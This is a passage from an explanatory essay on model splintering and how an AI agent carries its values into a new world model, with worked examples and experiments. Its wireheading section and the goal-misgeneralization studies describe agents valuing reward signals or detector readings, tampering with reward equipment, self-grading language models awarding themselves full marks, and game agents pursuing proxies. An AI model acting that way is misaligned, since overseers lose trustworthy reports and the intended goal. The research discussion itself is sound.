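Armstrong complains of the "weaselly terms" in his own definition of a natural refactoring. He doesn't specify how simple a candidate must be or how close to equal two candidates must be, and he suggests that splintering may come in degrees. These thresholds are hard to set even in the small language. At the pumping station, the next-shortest utility functions are 6 bits longer than the lamp, and the next-shortest bridges are 6 bits longer than the best one. An agent that counts only candidates within 5 bits of the shortest finds one bridge and one utility function, so it misses the problem. With a margin of 6 bits, it finds five of each. No margin gives the result in the table above, where the bridge is unique and the goal has splintered.

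A simpler test is to run both rules and compare the answers. They disagree about the pumping station and the patient, so in both cases the agent would know to ask, without needing a margin. The test can still miss a problem. Once the patient's agent learned one more counterpart, the two rules agreed on treating the signs and ignoring the infection.

A reader of Armstrong's proposal raised the opposite difficulty, that an unnatural exception may be the right one. Suppose the manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them alone, but a utility function that ignores those two objects looks just like the grue-like exceptions that the simplicity condition removes. The length of the exception depends on the robot's features. Picking out the displayed rube among a trillion objects takes about 40 bits, but with a feature d for "in the display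 case", the formula AND a NOT d is only 9 bits longer than the formula a. The exception is then short enough for the robot to list it and ask about it. A robot without that feature would never think of the question, and neither conservatism nor better questions would help it.

Another critic argued that Armstrong treats two different failures as one. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will probably label a white cat "dog", but its features and probabilities haven't changed. It has only been given an unfamiliar input, whereas in model splintering the learning system changes its own model. The critic thought the distinction mattered for prevention, because designers can handle unfamiliar inputs by controlling the environment or detecting when it changes, but must change the learning system to prevent the other failure. Armstrong answered that what works for one may well work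 for the other, and he later described a continuum from a repainted car to a complete change of ontology.

The distinction matters for the two translation rules. If the features stay the same, the shortest state mapping maps every state to itself and the old utility function carries over with its mistakes, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. An agent that searches again for the shortest utility function can notice that "black" and "cat-shaped" fitted the training pictures equally well. The critic also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every bad situation before it did harm. Armstrong did not claim that it would, and described detection as a matter of degree.

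### From the formalism to experiments

By the time of the interview, Armstrong had moved to Aligned AI, a company that works on concept extrapolation, his name for extending a concept across a splintering model. He had also restated the formalism in category theory, the mathematics of maps between structures. He told AXRP that the formalism could express any change of ontology, but he wasn't sure it was useful except as an aid to thinking. It is so general that one can easily construct toy worlds in which concepts extend well and others in which there are too many candidates and mistakes are too harmful. A designer therefore can't use it to determine which sort of world an agent is in.

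Armstrong expected experiments to answer that question and acknowledged how little anyone knew. An agent might rely heavily on human feedback, take the likeliest extension at each step, or start from people's views about how their values should change, but he could not say which would work. By 2023 supporters of the programme were arguing that concept extrapolation is necessary for aligning AI with human goals. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that anyone can do it reliably, because human goals rest on concepts that nobody has defined for every future situation. Armstrong's company began its experiments with image classifiers, mainly because they were the easiest place to start.

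## Whether a mapping keeps values from attaching to a stand-in

A stand-in, such as the lamp at the pumping station, is a feature that coincides on the overlap with what the programmer values but differs from it elsewhere. For an agent that learns from rewards, the most troublesome stand-in is the reward signal, because it matches the known utilities by construction. An agent that values the signal has a reason to tamper with the equipment that produces it. Researchers call this tampering wireheading.

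The shortest-utility rule accepts any short feature that fits the overlap, and "the reward signal is on" is about as short as features get. Defenders of the bridge can reply that a bridge must also preserve predictions, and that a signal behaves differently from what it signals. For example, painting an object red changes both the object and a camera's reading of it, while putting a red filter over the lens changes only the reading. A bridge that confused the object with the reading would mispredict the filter's effect, so the agent would reject it.

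### Five features and five readings

Armstrong's 2020 formalism includes a wireheading case based on the rubes and bleggs. The agent now tracks whether each object is red, smooth, a cube, dark, and filled with palladium. It also has a detector for each of these five features, so its model contains ten yes-or-no features, five for the object and five for the detector readings. Throughout training, every reading matches the object.

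Ten features allow 1,024 combinations, and all five readings are correct in only 32 of them. With ten letters, the small language has 14 symbols, at 4 bits each. Ten 4-bit formulas fit the label "rube", and half of them refer to a detector. An agent that broke the tie at random would have an even chance of valuing a detector reading.

Detector faults break the tie in favour of the stand-in. Suppose a computer issues rewards based on the colour detector's readings, and the detector misreads 3 of 1,000 objects. "The detector reads red" fits every reward, while "the object is red" needs a list of three exceptions, which takes 27.3 bits. After 10,000 objects with the same error rate, the list takes about 291 bits, so more training of this kind favours the stand-in even more. Having a person inspect each object and press a button to issue the reward removes the detector's advantage, but then "the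 person pressed the button" fits every reward.

Armstrong made the general point on AXRP, using the example of an AI trained on videos of happy people. The standard fear is that the AI fills the universe with such videos. He said this wireheaded reading always explains the training data best because it fits perfectly, but that the next best explanation is roughly the intended one, that people exist in the world and are sometimes happy. He argued that it would be much easier for an agent with a good world model to fit the data to people's happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he strongly believed this but had not proven it.

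If Armstrong is right, a designer could rule out the wireheaded reading and take the next one. But many candidates lie between a video file and a person's happiness, such as "a smiling face in front of a camera", and some look shorter than any description of happiness. One objection to his view is that the number of rival readings grows exponentially as the world model becomes more detailed, so the intended one gets a tiny share of the total weight. A possible answer is that readings on which people end up happy multiply too, but that helps only if most of the added detail is irrelevant to happiness, which nobody has shown.

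More data won't remove the wireheaded reading. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and finds that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The result is compatible with Armstrong's belief, but it means that something other than observation has to make the intended reading rank first.

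The same problem arises when language models grade their own work during training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) derives conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly beats working on the task, and tests the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and grades itself honestly gets an average reward of 0.7, while one that always gives itself full marks gets 1. An answer and its grade are easy to tell apart, but training that rewards only the grade gives the model no reason to value the answer.

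### What the old model has to contain

An agent with a state mapping starts from a utility function defined over the old model's states, so it doesn't need a reward signal to learn what to value. It can still value the wrong thing if the mapping matches an old feature to the wrong new one. Whether testing predictions prevents this error depends on the old model.

Suppose U is 1 if an object is red. In the new model, the agent's arm can lower a red filter over the camera, and the camera reads red if the object is red or the filter is down. The object is blue, but the agent lowers the filter and the reading turns red. A simple form of the test is to translate the states before and after the action, then compute how probable that change and that reading were under the old model.

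| Old model | Bridge that takes "red" from the object | Bridge that takes "red" from the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features for colour and reading; the arm changes only the reading | Passes | Fails, because the colour should have stayed the same |
| One feature, "red"; the arm has no effect on it | Fails, because the camera should have read blue | Fails, because "red" should have stayed false |
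| One feature, "red"; the arm makes it true | Fails on both the change and the reading | Passes |

The defence works in the first row, where the old model represented both features and how they respond to the arm. In the last row, the test selects the stand-in. A programmer could easily have written the old model in that row after seeing the arm move and the camera turn red several times. Adding a length criterion wouldn't help, because the mapping the programmer needs has already failed the test.

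In the middle row, both bridges fail, and the agent's choice between them depends on which errors the old model allows for. Suppose that in the old model the camera misreads one object in a hundred and objects never change colour unless someone paints them. The red reading of a blue object then gives the object-based bridge a penalty of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the reading-based bridge an infinite penalty. If the old model instead has a perfect camera and one arm movement in a hundred knocks a red object into the blue one's place, the penalties are reversed and the agent adopts the reading. So a single feature can be enough if the old model also allows for camera errors, and designers can write such sensor faults into it.

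If no action can separate the object from the reading, both bridges pass de Blanc's test, and the shortest-bridge rule leads to the same tie as the shortest-utility rule. The tie does little harm while the agent can't change the reading without changing the object. It becomes dangerous if engineers later give the agent an arm that can change the reading alone. De Blanc's models have a fixed set of actions, so his test can't cover actions added later.

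The forum post *Reward splintering for AI design* describes two ways such features can stop matching. In its main example, an agent earns reward when people click to say they are happy with an interaction. Smiles match the clicks almost perfectly until the agent meets smiling people who leave without clicking and bored people who click at random. The agent can learn about these cases by watching. The post's other example is an agent rewarded for enforcing the law. During training, the law was fixed or changed for reasons unconnected with the agent, but a powerful agent could get it rewritten. An old model that treated the law as fixed makes no prediction about that action, so a bridge has no prediction to preserve.

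An agent can have a feature for something it never observes directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists studying a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They observe it only through two sensors, A and B, each of which fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists conclude that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it is a pattern of five live cells.

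An old model built this way would separate the object from its signals, as the defence requires. It could do so because there are two sensors. A single sensor's readings would give the scientists much less reason to suppose that anything lay behind them. Even with two sensors, the scientists know the glider mainly as whatever makes A and B fire in sequence. If someone rigged the sensors to fire 100 steps apart, a bridge that had to preserve only the sensor pattern could map the rigging to "glider".

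### Game agents that learned the wrong goal

When a system fits a goal directly to rewards, more than one goal can fit, as in the simple platform game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the rewards equally well on every level.

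In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A two-part code would predict that improvement. In 2% of 100,000 levels, "the reward is at the right-hand end" would be wrong, and listing those 2,000 exceptions takes about 14,000 bits. "The reward is at the coin" needs no list, and the statement itself can't be nearly 14,000 bits longer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins in any position.

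Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments fit the code less well. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, long after location had stopped being a perfect predictor. An agent choosing the shortest two-part description should have switched much earlier.

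In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. "Yellow" and "diagonal line" each take one symbol in a language that has a word for each. The agent still preferred colour, so if it was minimising description length, it was using a language in which colours have shorter descriptions than shapes.

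Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies instead of the real goal, partly because proxies use simpler features. They also gave a reason unrelated to length, which is that a proxy may be denser, meaning that it gives the agent more frequent feedback than the real goal. In a maze where keys opened chests, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

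### Generating several candidates

Armstrong's image experiments aimed to produce more than one reading of the training data. In the happy-faces benchmark, he told AXRP, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The system then receives pictures in which the face and the word disagree, and must generate candidates for what the labels referred to. Armstrong linked this to wireheading, since an AI that could edit the text might write "happy" on unsmiling faces. He said fairly standard gradient descent was enough for the task, but he gave no accuracy figures.

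Double MNIST uses pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, labelled "zero" for two zeros and "one" for two ones. People see two features, the upper and lower digits, but every curve of either digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of predictive features. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, or the reverse, show that the useful division is between upper and lower. Pictures that mixed the left and right halves of a digit would suggest a different division. In the five-feature case, the detectors always match the objects during training, so unlabelled examples can't separate the detectors from the objects until the agent sees or causes a false reading.

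Other researchers call this approach diversification. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures a misleading feature by the proportion of cases in which it agrees with the true label. At 0.5 the feature is no help in predicting a two-way label, and at 1 it is a perfect stand-in. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) found that when the proportion was 1, models trained in the ordinary way used only the simplest feature and failed wherever that feature was misleading. Several methods designed for weaker correlations did no better, but models trained to disagree with one another on other data learned different features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one network with several outputs, discourages them from duplicating each other on unlabelled data, and uses a little extra information to choose between them. Its tests included photographs of birds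 in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the game. Their ACE agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. From these records and its original training, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at a picture of a high-scoring situation for each. Without that choice, a "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

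| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over random rightward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's small gain probably came from avoiding obstacles, since the researchers saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In the same situation, ACE turned back for the coin, which is good evidence that its goal had changed. The size of ACE's gain is harder to interpret, because only ACE practiced on levels with the coin moved. After the human choice, it trained on them for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the reward. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice with "go right" as its reward. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily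 check how it arrives at exactly two candidates.

The prudent agent could pick up the coin on its way to the wall. A wireheading agent might not be able to pursue both goals so easily, because videos of happy people and actual happy people compete for resources. If each total rose in proportion to spending, an agent that maximized the sum of the two totals' logarithms would spend half of a fixed budget on videos. Adding more mistaken candidates would shrink the share spent on people.

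### Predicting the concepts first

The experiments closest to the shortest-bridge rule test concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from those concepts alone. The concepts resemble the features of an old model, and the step from concepts to species resembles U. A standard network predicts the species directly from the picture, as the shortest-utility rule goes directly to V.

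*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared concept models with standard ones on TravelingBirds, a set of pictures in which the link between species and background changes between training and testing. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on a forest path during training and in a coffee shop during testing. The concept models made fewer errors because they relied less on the background.

They did so because several species share each concept. Suppose four species have black bills and each appears against its own background during training. The forest path then predicts "black-billed cuckoo" perfectly, but it appears with only one of the four black-billed species, so a network trained to detect black bills has to rely on the bird itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* cautions that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose.

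This is evidence that a bridge helps against stand-ins for the final label, such as backgrounds. It doesn't show that a bridge can resist wireheading, where the stand-in is a detector reading that takes the place of a concept. The readings of a faulty "black bill" detector would accompany all four species equally, so sharing the concept among them would not expose the fault. The concept models also learned from people's labels for every concept, while the standard models learned only from the species labels. The concept models' advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the mapping.

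Sutter and colleagues' results for flexible maps are another reason for caution. When a network appears to have found the right concepts, the match may come from the flexibility of its concept predictor.

### What would test the two rules directly

Simplicity matters in all these experiments, but none of them measures description length. The networks' biases depend on their architecture and training, and nobody has specified a description language in which those biases amount to favouring shorter descriptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* takes a partial step towards one with its two-part account of training, which fits the effect of moving 2% of the coins better than it fits the maze agent's persistence.

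The game agents also differ from the agents in the dispute because they learned ways of acting and did not start with a utility function over states. "Go right" is the researchers' description of what an agent did. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of their CoinRun agent learned different proxies. The part that chose actions moved the agent right, while the part that estimated future reward responded to a location, so there was no single V to measure. As with the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs, the networks' features did not change between training and testing, so these experiments do not test the translation between two models.

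A direct test could use a task that Armstrong sketched. A robot fixed in place uses a laser to move black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view, where another robot collects them. Later, the first robot becomes able to move. Its goal could now be to bring cubes to the same place in the room, or to have cubes appear at the bottom right of its view, which it could do by turning its head. The command to turn would exist from the beginning but have no effect while the robot was fixed in place.

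The experimenter would write the old utility function and two old models. The first model would have a single feature for the cube's position, and the second would have separate features for the cube's place in the room and its place in the image. The second could also include an occasional knock to the camera that shifts the image without moving the cubes. All the learners would receive the same new model and the same overlap. Formulas would be restricted to a language small enough for a computer to search exhaustively for the shortest ones.

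| Learner | What it receives | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Tested bridge | Old counterparts and both models' predictions | Length of the map, after rejecting maps that predict badly |
| Untested bridge | Old counterparts | Length of the map |
| Direct utility function | Old utilities | Length of V |
| Direct function with extra labels | Old utilities and old counterparts | Total length of V and of separate formulas for the old features |

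The last learner would also have to predict the old features, but its V wouldn't have to use them. It would therefore have the same labels as the untested bridge, so any difference between the two would come from requiring utility to be computed from the old states. The experimenter would repeat the search with many equivalent sets of features, since changing one feature reversed the result at the pumping station. The score would be how often the robot moves cubes to the right place when turning its head would also satisfy the stand-in.

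If the bridge's defenders are right, the tested bridge should beat the other three when the old model separates the room from the image. When the old model has one feature for both, the tested bridge should lose its advantage and may do worse than the others, because a map that follows the image will predict what the camera records more accurately than one that follows the room.

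## What to do with states the old model merged or never contained

A better model can split one old state into several, and the agent then has to decide whether it cares about the differences between them. The better model can also contain states the old one lacked. These have no old value, so the agent has to find values for them or leave them without any.

### One kind of carbon becomes several

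A standard example is an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, because the agent can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers knew chemistry but not nuclear physics, so the old model treats carbon atoms as identical basic objects. The agent then discovers that carbon atoms have nuclei, each with six protons but a varying number of neutrons. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, with seven. Carbon-14, with eight, is rare and radioactive.

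The shortest bridge depends only on the number of protons, so it maps all three forms to the same kind of atom in the old model. The agent is therefore indifferent between them.

The shortest-utility rule needs more evidence to reach the same answer. Suppose the agent knows the old counterparts of only the most common forms of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, which have 0, 6, 7 and 8 neutrons. "Six neutrons" picks out carbon as well as "six protons" does and is just as short. An agent that chose "six neutrons" would value boron-11, which has five protons and six neutrons, and would reject carbon-13. Examining one ordinary diamond atom by atom would correct the mistake, since about one atom in ninety is carbon-13. A bridge that has to preserve predictions avoids the mistake without that evidence, because protons determine how an atom bonds and boron doesn't bond like carbon.

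Carbon-14 is harder for the tested bridge. It bonds like carbon, but its weight almost exactly matches the old model's weight for nitrogen, and a diamond made of it would be about 17% heavier than an ordinary one of the same size. Every bridge fails at carbon-14 if the old model treats atomic weights and bonds as equally certain, but if the model allows for errors in weighing, translating carbon-14 as "carbon" fits best.

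Whether indifference is right depends on why the programmer wanted diamond. For drill bits, any of the three forms will do. For carrying heat away from electronics, nearly pure carbon-12 is better because it conducts heat about 50% better than natural diamond. The old model could not represent this difference.

An agent whose utility function rightly treats carbon isotopes alike may still have to tell them apart when it plans. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,730 years. For an atom to count as diamond after that time, it and its four neighbours must all still be carbon, which has a probability of (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. A carbon-14 diamond would therefore lose about 97% of its value even if the crystal held together, so an agent that cares about the future should prefer carbon-12.

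Pärnpuu discusses such cases as "multiple realizability", in which one category at one level of detail corresponds to several at another. He argues that simple bridge laws can't handle them, because the laws don't guarantee that the agent will use the correct concept. This objection is stronger against laws that hold in both directions than against φ, which only has to give each new state an old counterpart. But a difficulty remains in his example of eye colour, where different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. An agent that knows only one combination would not realise that it had a question to answer.

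The question is also harder when people care more about the old category. Suppose the old model contains persons as indivisible objects, and the new one describes brains and their abilities. A chimpanzee has much of what a person has, but a smaller frontal cortex and no human language. One boundary can give a shorter mapping or utility function than another, but that is no reason to care only about the creatures on one side of it.

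### A quantity with two heirs

Sometimes a single old quantity divides into two. In Newton's physics, an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In special relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass, m₀, doesn't depend on speed. Momentum divided by velocity does, and equals

m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 0.8c, the second is two thirds larger than the first.

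In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to. In his example, as described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Newtonian's word "mass" does not refer determinately to either relativistic quantity but "partially refers" to both, which is also called partial denotation. Field returned to the idea in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, using the phrase "heavier than" as people used it before Newton distinguished mass from weight. An object with both more mass and more weight than another was determinately heavier in their sense, but if an object on the moon has more mass and less weight than one on Earth, there is no fact about which of them was heavier.

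An agent could use the same test to rank outcomes, preferring one to another only if it is better under both of the concepts that replaced the old one. For example, the agent's goal might be to own the object with the greatest mass.

| Object | Rest mass | Momentum divided by velocity |
|---|---|---|
| A, at rest | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| B, moving at 0.6c | 2 kg | 2.5 kg |
| C, moving at 0.8c | 2 kg | 3.33 kg |

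The agent prefers A to B but has no ranking of A and C. Both translation rules would give it one. If the new model lists rest mass as a basic feature, rest mass has the shorter formula, and the agent takes A. If the model lists momentum and velocity instead, their quotient has the shorter formula, and the agent takes C.

Testing predictions doesn't settle the matter either, because rest mass and relativistic mass (momentum divided by velocity) each satisfy some of Newton's laws and break others. Suppose two balls, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, collide head-on at 0.6c and stick together, forming a lump at rest with a rest mass of 2.5 kg. The balls' rest masses add up to only 2 kg, which breaks Newton's law that mass is conserved. The total relativistic mass is 2.5 kg both before and after, but relativistic mass breaks the rule that mass doesn't depend on speed.

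The collision also helps explain Armstrong's claim that special relativity splinters "total rest mass". The total could mean the sum of the balls' separate rest masses, which is 2 kg, or the rest mass of the pair as one system, which is 2.5 kg even before they touch. At low speeds the two totals are almost equal. Armstrong also holds that inertial mass had only one real successor. The two claims are compatible if the mass of a single object has one successor and the mass of a collection has two.

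Some philosophers see less indeterminacy here. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, argues that special relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of an object, which fits rest mass. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, holds that scientific terms have imprecise definitions but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. But a maximising agent can't rely on the normal case. If accelerating an object raises its mass under one reading, the agent has a reason to seek out the speeds at which the readings differ.

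Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, traces such disagreements to how closely packed the possible referents are. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a term with few possible referents keeps its referent when the theory changes slightly, while a term with many close together may not. An agent's new model can define many quantities that match Newtonian mass at low speeds, since dividing m₀ by any other power of √(1 − v²/c²) gives another one. A length criterion removes most of them, but here it leaves two that a physicist would take seriously.

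It also matters whether the agent treats the question as undecided or as having an unknown answer. Field rejects the view, which he attributes to Timothy Williamson, that there is always a fact even where nobody could discover it. An agent built on Williamson's view might give each heir a probability of one half, in which case C would have an expected mass of 2.67 kg and the agent would take A. On Field's view, there is no fact for those probabilities to describe, and an answer from the programmer would be a new decision about the goal.

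### From nine items to ninety-nine

Suppose the new model contains states unlike any in the old one. The old model allowed between 0 and 9 valued items, and the utility function was U(n) = n. The new model allows between 0 and 99. Both models include the counts from 0 to 9, and q maps each of these to itself.

A bridge has to map each count above 9 to a number from 0 to 9. Two short ways to do this are min(n, 9), which treats every larger count as 9, and n mod 10, which keeps only the last digit. Each takes three symbols. The shortest utility function is n.

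| Items | min(n, 9) | n mod 10 | V = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 | 50 |
| 99 | 9 | 9 | 99 |

The agent must choose between 9 items for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 99 items and a 90% chance of none. Under either bridge, 99 items have a value of 9, so the gamble is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the agent takes the certain 9 items. Under V = n, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so the agent gambles.

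Defenders of the bridge can point out that their agent would never give up a certain 9 for a small chance of an enormous number, because no bridge gives any state more than the old maximum. Under V = n, an agent that came to believe a million items were possible would give up a certain 9 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million, which has an expected value of 10. If the number had no limit, a large enough prize could outweigh the certain 9 however small the chance of getting it. The programmer never thought about more than nine items and gave no sign of wanting such bets.

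Even with the bound, the agent would want spares. If each item has a 10% chance of breaking, nine items are worth 8.1 on average under min(n, 9), while twelve are worth 8.97. The agent would keep wanting more spares for as long as they reduced the chance of ending up with fewer than nine.

The drawback of the bound is that every unfamiliar count must be mapped to a count in the old model. With n mod 10, an agent that owned 50 items would throw one away, because 49 is worth 9 and 50 is worth nothing. This bridge looks absurd, but it can match the old model's predictions perfectly. Suppose the old model was based on a one-digit counter that goes from 9 back to 0. Adding or removing an item then changes n mod 10 exactly as the old model predicts, and the counter always shows the right digit. If the old model was instead based on a shelf that holds at most nine items, so that trying to add a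 tenth leaves nine, min(n, 9) predicts correctly when someone adds an item but can fail when someone removes one. Taking one item from 50 leaves 49, which still counts as 9, although the old model predicts 8.

The case for V = n is strongest when the items matter individually. If they are people rescued from a sinking ship, an agent using min(n, 9) values saving nine people and saving fifty the same. The programmer's ten numbers rise by one for each person, and it would be strange for that increase to stop exactly where the old model's states end.

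But the ten numbers also fit other patterns. Norton uses the functions y = x and y = sin x to show that two descriptions can nearly agree in one region and differ completely outside it. Similarly, the function 30 sin(n/30) is within 0.14 of n for every count from 0 to 9, so a programmer who rounded utilities to whole numbers would have written the same ten values. At 50 it gives 29.9, and at 99 it gives −4.7. The shortest-utility rule rejects this function because it is longer than n. That is a reasonable way to choose between guesses, but it is no evidence that the fiftieth item is worth as much as the fifth. If the items are guests at a dinner, for example, the fiftieth might be worth less.

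### Leaving some states without a value

A third possibility is a partial bridge, which maps new states to old ones where it can and leaves the rest without a value. In the counting example, it would cover only 0 to 9. This avoids inventing a counterpart for fifty items, but the agent still needs a way to choose between actions that might lead to states without a value.

An agent could treat every state without a value as worth 0. An agent with nine items would then refuse a tenth. Once the diamond agent accepted nuclear physics, almost every state it thought likely would contain no basic carbon atoms and would be worth 0 whatever it did. Its choices would depend entirely on any remaining chance that carbon atoms are basic after all. If it put that chance at one in a billion, it would prefer one extra gram of diamond in that unlikely world to a million tonnes in the world it believes in,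 because the gram would have an expected value of a billionth and the million tonnes would have an expected value of 0. Any other constant would lead to the same choices, as long as the agent can't change which physics is true.

The agent could instead ignore outcomes with no assigned value and average over the rest, but this rewards it for replacing bad outcomes with ignored ones. A plan with equal chances of nine items and none is worth 4.5. If the agent can arrange to end up with fifty items instead of none, and fifty items has no assigned value, the plan is worth 9. A plan with a 1% chance of nine items and a 99% chance of an outcome with no assigned value is also worth 9, so the agent would choose it over a plan certain to be worth 8.

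A more careful method gives each missing value a range and prefers one action to another only if it is better for every number in the range. If fifty or ninety-nine items could be worth anything from 0 to 9, the earlier gamble is worth at most 0.9, and the agent takes the certain 9. If they could be worth anything from 0 to 99, the gamble is worth between 0 and 9.9, and the agent can't rank the two options. So the agent still needs a view about how valuable an unfamiliar state could be, which was much of the difference between the two rules. When it can't rank its options, it can ask or act cautiously, but it may have to do this often, because almost any real action has some chance of an unfamiliar result.

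Leaving a gap is most convincing when the old question has lost its meaning. Suppose the goal is to make two lamps flash at the same time. In Newton's physics, two flashes are either simultaneous or not, but in special relativity the answer depends on who is measuring. If lamps 3,000 kilometres apart flash together for someone at rest beside them, they flash 7.5 milliseconds apart for someone travelling at 0.6c along the line between them. An agent in a laboratory on the ground can use the laboratory's measurements, but if an agent coordinates several fast spacecraft, nothing in the old goal favours one spacecraft's measurements over another's.

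The opposite of a gap is an old state with no counterpart in the new model. Pärnpuu's example is a system whose goal is to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. No new state should map to "sister found", so every new state is worth 0 and the system has nothing to pursue. This seems better than a bridge that maps finding a cousin to "sister found".

### A resource the old model did not contain

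A different gap appears when the new model keeps the old states but adds a new quantity. In Colthurst's example, an agent is risk-averse about a resource X, so it prefers a certain amount to an even chance of twice as much. It then discovers another resource, Y. Colthurst thinks only the agent's meta-preferences, or what it learns about exchanging one resource for the other, will make it risk-averse about Y. He adds that there is no predetermined right answer.

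For example, let U = √x, where x is the amount of X. A state in the new model has an amount x of X and an amount y of Y, and the overlap contains the states where y is 0. The table compares 4 units of Y for certain with an even chance of 8 units or none.

| Utility function | Certain 4 against the gamble, with no X | Certain 4 against the gamble, with 100 units of X |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 0 against 0 | 10 against 10 |
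| √(x + y) | 2 against 1.41 | 10.198 against 10.196 |
| √x + y | 4 against 4 | 14 against 14 |
| √x + √y | 2 against 1.41 | 12 against 11.41 |

All four functions match the old one when y is 0. The shortest function is √x and the shortest bridge is x, so under either rule the agent ignores Y and would use up the entire supply of Y to gain one more unit of X.

A bridge that has to preserve predictions can do better. Suppose X is a fuel and, in the old model, the agent's machines stop when it runs out. If they keep running on Y, a bridge that ignores Y gives wrong predictions. The bridge x + y gives correct ones if a unit of Y powers the machines as well as a unit of X. The translated utility is then √(x + y), so the agent treats Y with the same caution as X without anyone having to add a preference about Y. The discovery doesn't affect the shortest-utility rule, because the machines' behaviour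 doesn't change any known utility.

This works only if the old model describes what X does. If X appears there only as a number to increase, the agent has no behaviour to compare with Y's. It also fails if Y matters for a different reason than X does. If X is fuel and Y is the workers' free time, the agent can learn everything about how the machines run and still not know how much of Y it may risk.

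## Whether several values, and several shifts in a row, stay consistent

In most of the examples so far, the agent had one goal and changed its model once. A useful agent will probably have several goals whose definitions depend on one another, and it may change its model many times. The translation of one goal can then contradict the translation of another, and small mistakes can build up from one change to the next.

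### Relations that a bridge preserves

Suppose the old model has two utility functions, U₁ and U₂, and a third one that depends on them, U₃ = F(U₁, U₂). F could be a sum, a minimum or any other function. If φ maps each new state to a single old state, then for every new state s

U₃(φ(s)) = F( U₁(φ(s)), U₂(φ(s)) )

The left side is the translation of U₃, and the right side applies F to the translations of U₁ and U₂. The two sides are equal because all three utility functions take the same old state as input. Using one state mapping for all the old values therefore preserves every relation among them, including relations that nobody wrote down.

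Probabilistic bridges preserve less. They average old values, which preserves sums and fixed multiples but doesn't always preserve "and", "or", minimums or products. In de Blanc's five-cell corridor, new cell 3 is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. "In cell 2" and "in cell 3" therefore each translate to about 0.5 there, and "in cell 2 or cell 3" translates to about 1. In the old corridor, the "or" value equalled both the sum and the maximum of the other two values. After translation it still equals their sum, but their maximum is only about 0.5.

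### Both tanks full, but not "both tanks full"

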